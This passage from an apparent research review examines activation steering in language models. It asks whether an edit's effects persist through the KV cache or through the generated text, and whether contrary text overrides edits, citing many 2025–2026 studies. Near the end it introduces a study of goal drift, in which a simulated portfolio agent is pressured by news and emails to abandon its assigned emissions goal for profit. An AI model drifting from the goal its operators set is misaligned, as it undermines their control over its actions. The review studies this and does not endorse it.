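3. At the last position of this second prompt, they replaced the activation at one layer with a saved one from the same layer.
4. They let the model continue and checked its answer.

They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers. Llama solved 85% of the problems with written reasoning and 9% when told to answer directly. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those that Llama's written reasoning had got wrong. The result for Qwen was similar.

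"At least one" is a lenient standard, since a typical problem allows thousands of patches. In Llama's wrong chains, 13% of patches worked on average, and the median was 8%. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, about a fifth still gave the right answer. Most successes therefore depend on what the saved activation contains, but a random vector is sometimes enough.

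A patch can succeed without containing the answer. When a patch made Llama write out a full solution despite the instruction, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when Llama produced only a number. One problem said that George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears, and asked how many fruits he has. In its original reasoning, Llama calculated 145% of 200 as 29 and got a total of 229. After a patch from the word "find", it calculated 45% of 200 as 90, which gave 290 pears and the correct total of 490. The patch seems to have prompted Llama to attempt the problem again.

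Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than later ones. Because of the causal mask, an activation from before a mistake can't reflect that mistake. If patching it in leads to the right answer, this shows only that the model hadn't yet gone wrong, not that it still held the right answer after writing a wrong one, which would be more surprising.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) combined many of these activations in a follow-up on 25 tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. For each question, they averaged the activations whose patches had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then rotated the last activation of the direct-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning, and the model wrote only about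 19 tokens per question.

However, the researchers had to know the right answer to each question to sort the activations into those that worked and those that failed. Accuracy stayed at 46% when they averaged the directions over a whole task and used the result for every question. The gain came from directions fitted to individual questions using the known answers, so we can't infer from it how often the model would have found the right answer without that help.

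## After an activation edit stops, is its effect carried by the cache or by the text?

Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both kept steering until the model had answered. To find out which effects of an edit persist after it stops, researchers have to switch it off and look at what the model writes next.

Suppose a user asks for a holiday idea, and a researcher adds a vector for snow only at the last token of the prompt. The model replies "How about skiing in Norway?" and two sentences later recommends warm gloves. The edit could have influenced this response in three ways.

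- Directly, by changing the activations at the edited position and therefore the probabilities for the very next token.
- Through the cache, because the edited position leaves altered keys and values that later positions read.
- Through the text, because the model has now written "skiing" and continues from there.

In the steering formula from Mishra and colleagues, the direct effect is the added vector λv, which disappears when steering stops. The altered history of activations and tokens remains.

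The text also acts through the cache, so the cache route refers only to the difference between the cache left by the edited run and the one the model would build from the same text without the edit. The edit also changes the entries at later, unedited positions, because the model uses the altered entries to compute them. Restoring only the edited positions would therefore leave some of the edit's effect in the cache, so researchers have to rebuild the cache from the text.

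### Replaying the same words

The replay test isolates the cache route by holding the text fixed.

1. Researchers generate a response with the edit and save its tokens.
2. They feed the saved tokens through the model one at a time, with the edit at the same positions as before.
3. They feed the same tokens through again without the edit.
4. They compare the probability of each token in the two runs.

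Where no edit is active, any difference between the two runs must come from the cache, as long as both runs build their caches in the same way and therefore round numbers the same way. If "gloves" is equally probable in both runs, the words about skiing were enough to produce it.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran this test on a method for shortening a model's reasoning. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and check work that was already right. To discourage this, Vitenko took 35 points in one chain of thought where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt. A second model described the activation at each point in words, including a guess at what would come next. Vitenko replaced the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue, had a third model convert both descriptions back into activations, and averaged the differences. The result is a single steering direction, N, which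 the program adds at paragraph breaks:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

N has length one, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation. This cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

A single edit strongly affects the text immediately after it. At paragraph breaks where the model had originally written "Wait" next, 96.5% of fresh continuations opened with doubt. One weak edit towards continuing, specific to that point, lowered this to 74.2%. With a random vector of the same length, it was 94.1%.

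For the replay test, Vitenko used 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in total, with the edit at every paragraph break in the reasoning. About 1% of the tokens came right after an edit. For these tokens, the median ratio of the probability with the edit to the probability without it was 793, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.1% to 79%. A high ratio is expected here because the model chose these tokens under steering. The edit could affect all the other tokens only through the cache. Their median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of the ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and only 30 above 10.

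In this setting, the edit seems to work mainly by changing how a paragraph opens. Once the model has written "Therefore" instead of "Wait", the rest of the paragraph follows from that opening.

The test covers one model of 1.7 billion parameters, one kind of direction and one subject, with edits at no more than a few per cent of tokens. The measurement also favours a small result, because much of the text in a mathematical solution is nearly certain given what precedes it, and the probability of such a token can hardly rise, whatever is in the cache. The remaining 0.9% of ratios still amount to about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per answer, and a few of those could matter if they fall where the solution might have gone another way.

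The other feature is that every break in the reasoning had an edit, so the opening token of each paragraph, where the model either expresses doubt or doesn't, is among the 1% of tokens that the edit reached directly. The test therefore can't show whether earlier edits, still in the cache, would have made "Wait" less likely at an unedited break. A run that skipped the edit at one late break would show this.

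Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measured the effect of an edit one step later in Llama-3.1-8B. Morise added a vector at layer 16 for a single token, then continued with either a prepared next token or the token the model had picked under the edit. Morise broke the activations down into features and compared how often each was active with its frequency in a set of reference texts. At the next step, the two versions looked very similar. The edit was still detectable, but each measurement pooled four tokens, including the edited one, and Morise attributes most of the remaining trace to that overlap. Morise concludes that steering must continue for its effect to last.

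This is weaker evidence against the cache route than it looks. Morise took the next-step readings at layer 16, apparently at the same point in the layer where the vector went in. An edit there changes the keys and values only in higher layers. With the token held fixed, those changes can't affect layer 16 at the next step, so a reading there would show no carry-over even if the edit strongly affected the higher layers.

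### When edits pile up

A small trace in the cache might still matter if many edits add up. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* explains how edits could accumulate under continuous steering. Each edit changes the cache entries in all higher layers at its position. Later positions attend to those changed entries and are also edited, so the model drifts further from its normal states than it would after a single edit.

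Vitenko found no sign of such a buildup. In an earlier test with steering at every paragraph break, less than 1% of paragraphs opened with doubt at every stage of the answer, up to the 50th paragraph. Without steering, the share was around 40% from the sixth paragraph on. The steered answers didn't become more repetitive either. But Vitenko edited activations at only 3 to 5% of the tokens, which may be why nothing built up. Vitenko contrasts this with *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where edits at every token accumulated in the cache and made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

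Some kinds of steering degrade long conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept for 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic. That share fell from 36% to 10% with a widely used method, as the model got stuck repeating itself, but only from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method.

The paper links the decline of the older methods to the persistent cache, but the text could explain much of it. A model that has already repeated a sentence three times is likely to repeat it again, whether or not its cache contains any edits. The score also fell from 91% to 71% when the model had only a written instruction, so the score falls in long conversations even without edits. Replaying the late turns with a rebuilt cache would show how much of the decline depends on the edits.

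How strong an edit can be also depends on how many tokens are edited and where they are. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set a maximum strength for each choice of positions, guided by the strength at which the output became corrupted. For a Llama model, the maximum was 80 when steering only the last token of the prompt, 5 when steering every prompt token, and 3 when steering the prompt and the response. It was also 80 when steering every token of the response and none of the prompt. A Gemma model showed the same pattern. The first three limits fit the idea that edits add up. However, if edits simply accumulated from token to token, the limit for steering only the response should have been lower than the limit for a single token, unless the responses were very short.

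### One edited token and a long response

The effects of a single edit before the response begins can last for the whole response, even though sparse edits leave so little in the cache. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout the response with steering only the last token of the prompt, which they call Prefix Steering. They tested two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks concerned safety, sentiment and politeness, and two concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem.

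Steering one token often kept much of the control of continuous steering and hurt the model's accuracy on other questions less, though continuous steering was stronger in some settings. In one example, a user asked for instructions for making a dangerous drug. The edit led the model to open with "Sorry", and the model went on to refuse with no further steering.

The text easily explains the refusal, since a response that begins with "Sorry" nearly always continues as a refusal. The answer format is harder to explain this way. The model had to end its solution with a line such as "The answer is 12", either in plain text or with the number in a box. It could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the format mattered only in the last line. Zhu and Zhu made the steering vector by comparing prompts with and without the format instruction, so the edited position may have worked like a stored instruction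 that the model read at the end. But the model could also have mentioned the format early on, or adopted a layout that led to it.

Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments do not distinguish between a lasting internal state and an effect that passes through the generated tokens. Researchers could use the replay test to distinguish them. They would cut a steered solution just before its last line, rebuild the cache without the edit, and check whether the model still used the requested format.

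What Zhu and Zhu do provide is an argument that the cache route is possible in principle. Attention at position p adds up the values of earlier positions, weighted by α(p, j). Suppose we add λr to the vectors at a set of positions S, and suppose that this leaves the attention weights as they were. If W is the matrix that turns vectors into values, the attention output changes by

λWr · Σ α(p, i), summed over the positions i in S

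Adding a stronger edit, βr, at a single position j changes it by βWr · α(p, j). The two are equal when

β = λ · Σ α(p, i) / α(p, j)

For example, if position p attends equally to five positions, one edit of strength 5λ has the same effect on it as five edits of strength λ. Zhu and Zhu tested this in OLMo 3 7B by comparing a single edit with steering over 128 tokens. Among the strengths they tried, the predicted one came closest on average to the attention output that steering produced.

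They also prove that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token can give the same output from an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. In this sense, an edited cache entry can stand in for a written instruction. Both results treat one head at a time and hold the rest of the context fixed. The right edit strength depends on where p attends, which changes from one position to the next. The results show how a single edited entry could affect later positions, but not how much of the answer format depended on it.

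A brief edit can also make a model start reasoning in writing. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer directly and steered one or a few features only at the first step of the response. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and its average response grew from 17 tokens to 83. When instructed to reason step by step instead, it reached 79.3% accuracy with an average of 234 tokens. Neither the edit nor the instruction helped this model on graduate-level science questions.

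He and colleagues didn't test what sustains the reasoning after the first step. The text would often be enough, because a response that opens with one line of working tends to continue with more. An edited cache entry could have the same effect by making the prompt look like a request for reasoning.

### Editing nothing but the cache

Some methods edit only stored cache entries, which rules out the direct route. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* edits the cache once, at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. The edit vectors came from examples with and without written reasoning. This edit increased the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's responses from 156 tokens to 297.

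The same method could set the style of the reasoning. With vectors made from reasoning in numbered steps, a small model (360 million parameters) used numbered steps in 95% of its responses. The rate was also 95% for reasoning by cause and effect and 90% for reasoning by analogy, but only 35% and 15% for two less common styles. Each style was tested on 20 questions.

Pustovit edited only the cached values. The edit was the difference between the values for careful code, which checks its inputs and handles errors, and those for careless code:

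V(steered) = V + α · (V(careful) − V(careless))

Pustovit couldn't edit keys in this way. The models tested rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, and adding keys from different positions made most of the output incoherent.

The edit raised Qwen3-8B's score for careful coding from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale of 0 to 9, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting the examples in the prompt as text raised the scores to 3.67 and 3.80, so the edit produced about 43% of the text's improvement in both models. In Qwen3-8B, editing only the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them, while editing only the last third had almost no effect.

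Pustovit points out that no text could have produced the edited cache, which is consistent with the theorem by Mishra and colleagues on steered activations. So something other than a verbal description of the examples must have started the change in the model's code.

These two studies show that altered cache entries are enough to start a behaviour. It is unclear whether the entries also sustain it, because both studies let the model write freely. For instance, all the responses steered towards analogy began with "Just like", and after that the words alone would favour an analogy. The cache swap by G. and Lindsey was a stricter test because it changed the model's verdict on a response that was already written, but its replacement entries came from a real prompt, not from a steering edit.

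### Crossing the text with the cache

Researchers need four conditions to measure the effects of the cache and the text separately. They use one text that the model wrote with the edit on and one that it wrote with the edit off. For each text, they build the cache once with the edit and once without it. They then switch the edit off and measure the same later choice in all four conditions.

With a clean cache, the difference in the model's behavior between the two texts measures the effect of the words. To measure the effect of the altered entries, we hold the text fixed and compare the two caches. If the altered entries have the same effect on both texts, the two effects add. Otherwise, one depends on the other. For example, altered entries that mattered only when the words agreed with them would have an effect on the steered text and none on the other.

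In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran all four conditions while studying whether models act on internal states that resemble pleasant or unpleasant feelings. They derived their steering vector from the difference between activations on passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and activations on passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread.

1. The model visits two zones with arbitrary names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. On each visit, it writes a few sentences about its present experience.
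2. During the visits to one of the zones, chosen at random, the researchers steer the model towards pleasantness or unpleasantness. They vary the strength between sessions.
3. They switch the steering off and have the model choose the zone in which to continue.

They measured the preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as

m = log p(S) − log p(U)

and computed m twice, with the original cache and with one rebuilt from the same words without steering. In a second set of sessions, the model wrote all its passages without steering, and Berg and Kaiser applied the edit only while building the cache from the finished text. The table shows what happened in OLMo-2-32B as the steering became more positive.

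| | Cache built without the edit | Cache built with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Text written without steering | No preference on average, because the zone is random | Preference for the steered zone grows |
| Text written under steering | Preference for the steered zone grows | Preference generally grows faster |

The words and the altered cache entries therefore both affected the choice. Edits in random directions had much smaller effects through the cache, centred near zero, so neither rounding nor general disturbance can explain the result. The effects of the words and the cache were roughly additive, since the cache effect was about the same size whichever text the model had written. In three of the seven models, Berg and Kaiser detected a difference in the cache effect between the two texts, but it was only 11 to 16% of the effect.

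The cache effect was clear in five of the seven models (8 to 32 billion parameters), but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. When they combined the results of both questions, in all seven models the vector had more effect than any of 24 random directions. But in Qwen3-32B this result came entirely from the avoidance question, and in Gemma-3-27B the effect shrank at the strongest settings.

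The cache carried the effect even when each visit contained only the zone's name and an empty response, with no written description. Most of the models could still copy an earlier passage word for word, so steering had not simply erased the text. Negative steering in the cache could reverse the choice even when the passages favoured the zone.

How the model uses such a trace seems to depend on its training. Berg and Kaiser ran the same transcripts through four versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages. In the version trained only to predict text, neither the words nor the altered cache had much influence on the choice. Both effects grew much stronger in a later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They applied the same vector at the same positions each time, so a trace in the cache isn't enough unless the model also uses it when it chooses.

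### Why one replay found almost nothing and another found a clear effect

Differences between the experiments could explain why Berg and Kaiser's results seem to conflict with Vitenko's. Vitenko edited about one token in a hundred, whereas Berg and Kaiser edited whole turns of a conversation. Berg and Kaiser also found larger effects with more visits or stronger steering. This supports the idea that the traces of edits can add up, although a single strong exposure tended to have more effect than the same total spread over several.

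The text also constrained the model's output less in Berg and Kaiser's experiment than it does in a mathematical solution. The zones had meaningless names, and in the second set of sessions the passages about them were equally pleasant on average. Little in the text favored either zone, so even a weak trace of the edit could determine which one the model chose. If this explanation is right, tokens with several plausible continuations should show larger ratios than the rest in Vitenko's test. Differences in model size or the kind of vector could also explain the gap.

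However, a preference for a zone is not a plan, because the model faces that choice only when someone asks and did not have to prepare for it while writing about its visits. Zhu and Zhu's answer formats are closer to a plan, since the model has to reach a particular last line after a long solution, but Zhu and Zhu did not vary the text and the cache independently. The most informative condition for that task would be a solution written without steering, with the edit present only in the cache. If the model then ended with the steered format, the effect could not have come from the text of the solution.

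## Do activation edits lose when they contradict text already written?

Suppose a model has recommended skiing in Norway and warm gloves, and a researcher then adds a vector for beaches to its activations. The next item on the packing list could be a scarf or sunscreen. The claim that text overrides edits predicts a scarf, but it has weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, contrary text only makes an edit less likely to change the output. In a stronger version, enough contrary text will override any given edit. In the strongest, contrary text always overrides the edit, whatever the edit is.

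A failed edit alone doesn't support any of these, because it might have failed with any text. A proper test keeps the edit the same and varies how much of the text contradicts it.

### One edited position among many

The usual argument for the claim is that attention dilutes the edit. When the model chooses the next item, the newest position mixes values from "skiing", "Norway", "gloves" and other words that suggest cold weather. If it attends equally to 20 positions and the researcher has edited one, the edited position supplies 5% of the mix. The other 19 all suggest cold weather, so the edit has to be strong to change the result.

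This assumes that the edit doesn't attract extra attention to its own position. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found some support for that in steering towards refusal. Freezing all the attention scores during steering reduced performance by only 8.83%, so steering worked mostly by changing the information attention copies rather than the positions it copies from.

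But attention is rarely spread evenly. One head in Gemma-3-27B, for example, attends almost only to the rhyme word, so within that head other positions barely dilute an edit made there. An edit at the newest position also directly affects the next token, and attention doesn't dilute that effect.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which the position of the edit decides the outcome. They had Llama-3.1-8B copy "It is snowing" and steered the model towards the past tense.

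- Editing only the last verb token in the prompt, the full stop or the prompt's final token changed nothing.
- Editing all the verb tokens in the prompt gave "It was snowing".
- Editing only the generated word "It", just before the verb, also gave "It was snowing".
- Editing from the first generated verb token onwards came too late, because the model had already written "is".

All the verb tokens in the prompt indicate the present tense, so after one is changed, the model can still copy the others. An edit at "It" succeeds even though the prompt is unedited, because it acts directly on the choice of verb. Klerings and colleagues examined only three sentences per task this way. Edits to the prompt failed altogether when the task was to change a sentence's tense instead of copying it.

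They also ran larger tests, steering the newest position at every step. When the model could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense in a well-formed sentence 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When the prompt contained worked examples and a sentence to copy or convert, success rates for tense and for aspect (such as "is driving" versus "has driven") ranged from 18% to 73%. Aspect was harder to steer even in free sentences, at 66% and 51%, so the context explains only part of the lowest rates. The results still support the weakest version of the claim and count against the strongest, since steering often succeeded even when the examples called for a different tense or aspect.

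### How many contrary examples cancel an edit?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied both the text and the activation edit. They asked each model whether it would make a given statement. Before the question, they placed up to 128 examples of the assistant answering as a particular persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. At the same time, they steered the model towards or away from that persona, at 29 strengths.

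Their formula predicts the log-odds that an answer fits the persona. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't, so log-odds of zero mean a 50% probability.

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and b is the starting point without steering or examples. N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count. The exponent α makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. It is unrelated to the attention weights α(p, j).

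The formula comes from Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior and each example as evidence. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely choice:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With made-up values of a = 2, b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds of the persona are 2m − 3 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), its probability reaches 50% after N = 9 examples. Steering away from the persona with m = −1 lowers the log-odds by 2, so the same 9 examples give a probability of only 12%, and reaching 50% takes 25. With m = −2, it takes 49. Cancelling the first unit of steering takes 16 more examples and cancelling the second takes another 24, because each further example adds less evidence.

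The formula adds the effects of the text and the edit, so the larger one prevails. If α is below 1, enough examples will outweigh any fixed edit, which is the middle version of the claim. A stronger edit can outweigh those examples, but only within a limited range of strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 on some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Well beyond that range, the answers moved towards 50% even after many examples. An edit that strong stops the model from following the text but doesn't produce the intended behaviour. Within the range where the formula held, long contexts brought the persona close to its maximum at every steering strength.

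For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results. The predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern but needed only a few examples. However, the researchers fitted four parameters for each combination of model and persona, using averages over 100 sequences of examples. The formula therefore describes average behavior and may predict individual responses less well.

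This may not fully apply to a model's own writing, because Bigelow and colleagues supplied all the examples. A model can't tell from the tokens alone who wrote them, so supplied answers may work much like its own. But a model that writes under steering usually produces text that agrees with the steering, so the text adds evidence in the same direction as the edit. The two conflict mainly when the edit starts after the text is written or goes against the prompt.

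The formula also assumes that the edit's push stays the same size as the context grows. An edit at one early position might weaken as later positions divide their attention among more tokens, and fewer contrary sentences would then cancel it.

### Recovery in the middle of a steered answer

A model sometimes returns to the user's question while activation steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this in five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026).

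1. They asked one of 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate a probability.
2. At every token of the response, they strengthened a feature unrelated to the question.
3. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average.
4. Another model split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, then scored each attempt.

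In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and strengthened a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% it recovered, meaning that its last attempt was better than its first. The other four models recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, the five models never started over in 7,892 responses, so the steering caused the restarts. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so recovery doesn't depend on one way of building the vector.

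More than 96% of Llama-3.3-70B's steered responses showed no visible recovery. Some of these had never left the topic, so the recovery rate among derailed responses must be higher than 3.8%. It can't be much higher, because the average first attempt scored only 26. The count also leaves out responses that drifted back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to find these but dropped it, because responses it scored at 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 when a human scored them.

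The model recovered most often when the edit was slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker edits didn't push the response off topic, and stronger ones made the model repeat itself, which left it unable to recover.

#### The 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing the model's activations on correct question-answer pairs with its activations on shuffled pairs, and found 26. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of responses that started over from 7.4% to 5.5%, a drop of 25%. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were active about as often and as strongly caused no drop.

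These features contribute to recovery, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. Only about half of the features were clearly more active when the answer didn't fit the question. On 20 new questions, removing either that half or the rest lowered the recovery rate, but the numbers are small, with 12 recoveries in about 240 responses before the removal and 7 to 9 after it.

Adding an instruction to the prompt had a much larger effect. When instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it start over more often, but didn't change the share of restarts that improved the answer.

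### What prompts the model to start over?

The model could be reacting to the off-topic text it has written or to the altered activations. To separate these, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the same model, without steering, with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses. The unsteered model started over in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in a matched set of steered responses. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

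The model can restart without detecting the edit, because the prompt and the off-topic text are enough to trigger a restart. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers kept only overall figures for the steered comparison.

The prompt must be part of the cue, since a paragraph about body positions is off topic only in relation to the question. This changes how the experiment bears on the override claim, because the text the model has just written agrees with the edit, while the user's question conflicts with both. When the model recovers, the older text has outweighed both the edit and the newer text that the edit produced.

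The 26 features became less active as the restart approached, while features linked to apologising and correcting became more active. These changes could be preparation for the restart or a response to the off-topic text, so their timing doesn't show that the model noticed the steering.

It is less clear what keeps the model on topic after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text for 447 recoveries, based only on how relevant the text was to the question.

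| What the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| Steered text that continues an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| Text that the steered model wrote after correcting itself | 54.5 |

On-topic text helps the model resist the edit, as the formula from Bigelow and colleagues would predict. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that this text explains about half of the improvement after a restart. They suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that the correction sets off. Selection probably explains some of it too, because the researchers chose cases in which the model had recovered. This raises the average for the text after the correction but not for the newly generated continuations.

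### How intact positions make up for damaged ones

If agreeing tokens can outweigh one altered token, a model should also tolerate damage to part of its prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in small transformers trained to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the text rather than the activations, so their results apply to activation edits only by analogy.

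Researchers ran models on a damaged prompt, replaced the activations at some positions with those from the intact prompt, and measured how much the score for the correct next token changed. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, replacing activations at the damaged positions had about 20 times as much effect as replacing them at the intact positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more. In the last layers, nearly all of the effect came from the position where the model makes the prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

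Garg and Beck describe this as repair in two phases. But part of the pattern would appear in any transformer. The two prompts differ only at the damaged positions, so patching other positions in early layers changes little. In later layers, the information has to reach the last position, because the model makes its prediction there. The shift shows where the relevant information is at each depth, but it would also occur if the model failed to repair the damage.

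The accuracy results are more relevant to edits. The ten-layer model, trained only on intact sequences, still got half of its answers right when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After further training on sequences with half the numbers damaged, it reached the same accuracy with 90% damaged. The few intact numbers therefore contained enough information to find the rule, but the original model couldn't use it. Similarly, whether text can compensate for an edit may depend on the model's training as well as on what the text contains.

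In the pretrained models, answering questions about facts stated in a passage was the most fragile task. This makes sense if recovery depends on redundancy, because a number sequence shows its rule many times, while a passage may give a date only once. By the same reasoning, an edit should be harder to overcome when it changes the only position that contains a piece of information.

### Other reasons an edit can fail

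Researchers sometimes see an edit fail and conclude that the model resisted it. At least four other explanations are possible.

The vector may point in the wrong direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) notes that the standard steering vector shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that a vector's reliability depends on how clearly the two sets of examples used to build it separate in activation space. A vector may also favour a particular word when the researcher wanted to change an idea. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the researchers changed which label stood for which answer. Unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old word.

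An edit may lose because it is in the wrong layer. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. The edit also has to stay in place through some of the later layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that an added vector lost its task-specific effect when it was subtracted again a few layers later.

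The edit may be too weak or too strong. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering tends to express the intended concept more clearly, but beyond some point it makes the text less fluent and the model worse at following instructions.

Later layers can also suppress an edit that is too weak. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gradually moved activations away from their natural values and passed them through several layers. Near natural activations, the layers compressed differences, so a small change had relatively little effect on the output. Between two natural activations, they found a zone where the layers stretched differences. They compare this to neighbouring basins, where a small push leaves the activation in its original basin and a large enough one moves it into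 the next.

One experiment steered Llama from English to Chinese. When the steering strength was chosen separately for each token, so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin, the most probable next token was Chinese 78% of the time on text from outside Wikipedia. With the best fixed strength, it was Chinese 75% of the time. Some failures of fixed-strength steering therefore come from steering too weakly or too strongly, but choosing the strength for each token helps only a little.

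Finally, other parts of the network may cancel the edit within the same forward pass. When researchers disable one component, later components often seem to compensate, which is known as self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers also correct one another when nothing has been disabled, several times on nearly every token. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. On a task about factual statements in four models, they found components that always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. Disabling the source of the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. If such components also oppose steering, they would cancel part of an edit whatever the text contained.

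Applying the same edit to different texts would help show whether the text overrides the edit or the edit fails for another reason. If the edit fails even with neutral text, it probably has the wrong direction, layer or strength, or other parts of the network counteract it. If it works with neutral text but fails more often as contradictory sentences accumulate, the text is the likely cause. The experiment that failed to steer GPT-OSS 20B didn't include this comparison, so it isn't evidence that the model's written reasoning overrode the edit.

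### When edits win and when they lose

Activation edits have the least effect when the text leaves only one acceptable continuation. Finlayson and colleagues tried to steer a model from English to Chinese, but some next tokens stayed English even at the best possible steering strength for each token, mainly where the text ended partway through an English word. A single edit also tends to lose when several unedited tokens contain the same information, as with the verb tokens in "It is snowing".

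Activation edits work best just before a choice that the text has not yet settled. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B at only the first token of its response to "Why is the sky blue?", when there was no response text to contradict, and it refused to answer. Zhu and Zhu found that brief steering at the start also worked better than a written instruction to get models to give a mathematical answer in plain text. They suggest that the instruction was weaker because models tend to put such answers in a box. Text is therefore not generally stronger than an edit when both have to overcome a habit from training.

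Editing more positions usually helps. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that steering every token worked substantially better than steering only the last token of the prompt. A repeated edit doesn't have to rely on a trace in the cache, and Vitenko's repeated edits did not fade.

An activation edit can override opposing text even after the edit has stopped. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, steering that remained in the cache reversed the choice of zone. This result rules out the strongest version of the claim but is compatible with the additive formula.

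## Can a plan be changed by changing the text?

Suppose someone changes "skiing in Norway" to "surfing in Portugal" in the model's holiday reply and has the model continue. The program has to recompute the cache from the changed words onwards, so the stored keys and values match the new text. If the model works out its packing list from that text, it should recommend sunscreen. But the reply also mentions warm gloves, which still fit the Norway plan. Text that supports the old plan can weaken the effect of an edit made elsewhere in the reply.

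An agent's text contains many such passages, including its instructions and the record of its actions and their results. Researchers can change one passage, leave the others as they are, and see which one the agent follows.

### Distance or imitation?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Their agents manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each step covers one quarter of trading. The agents also receive news articles and emails that favour the opposite goal, profit, but contain no order to switch.

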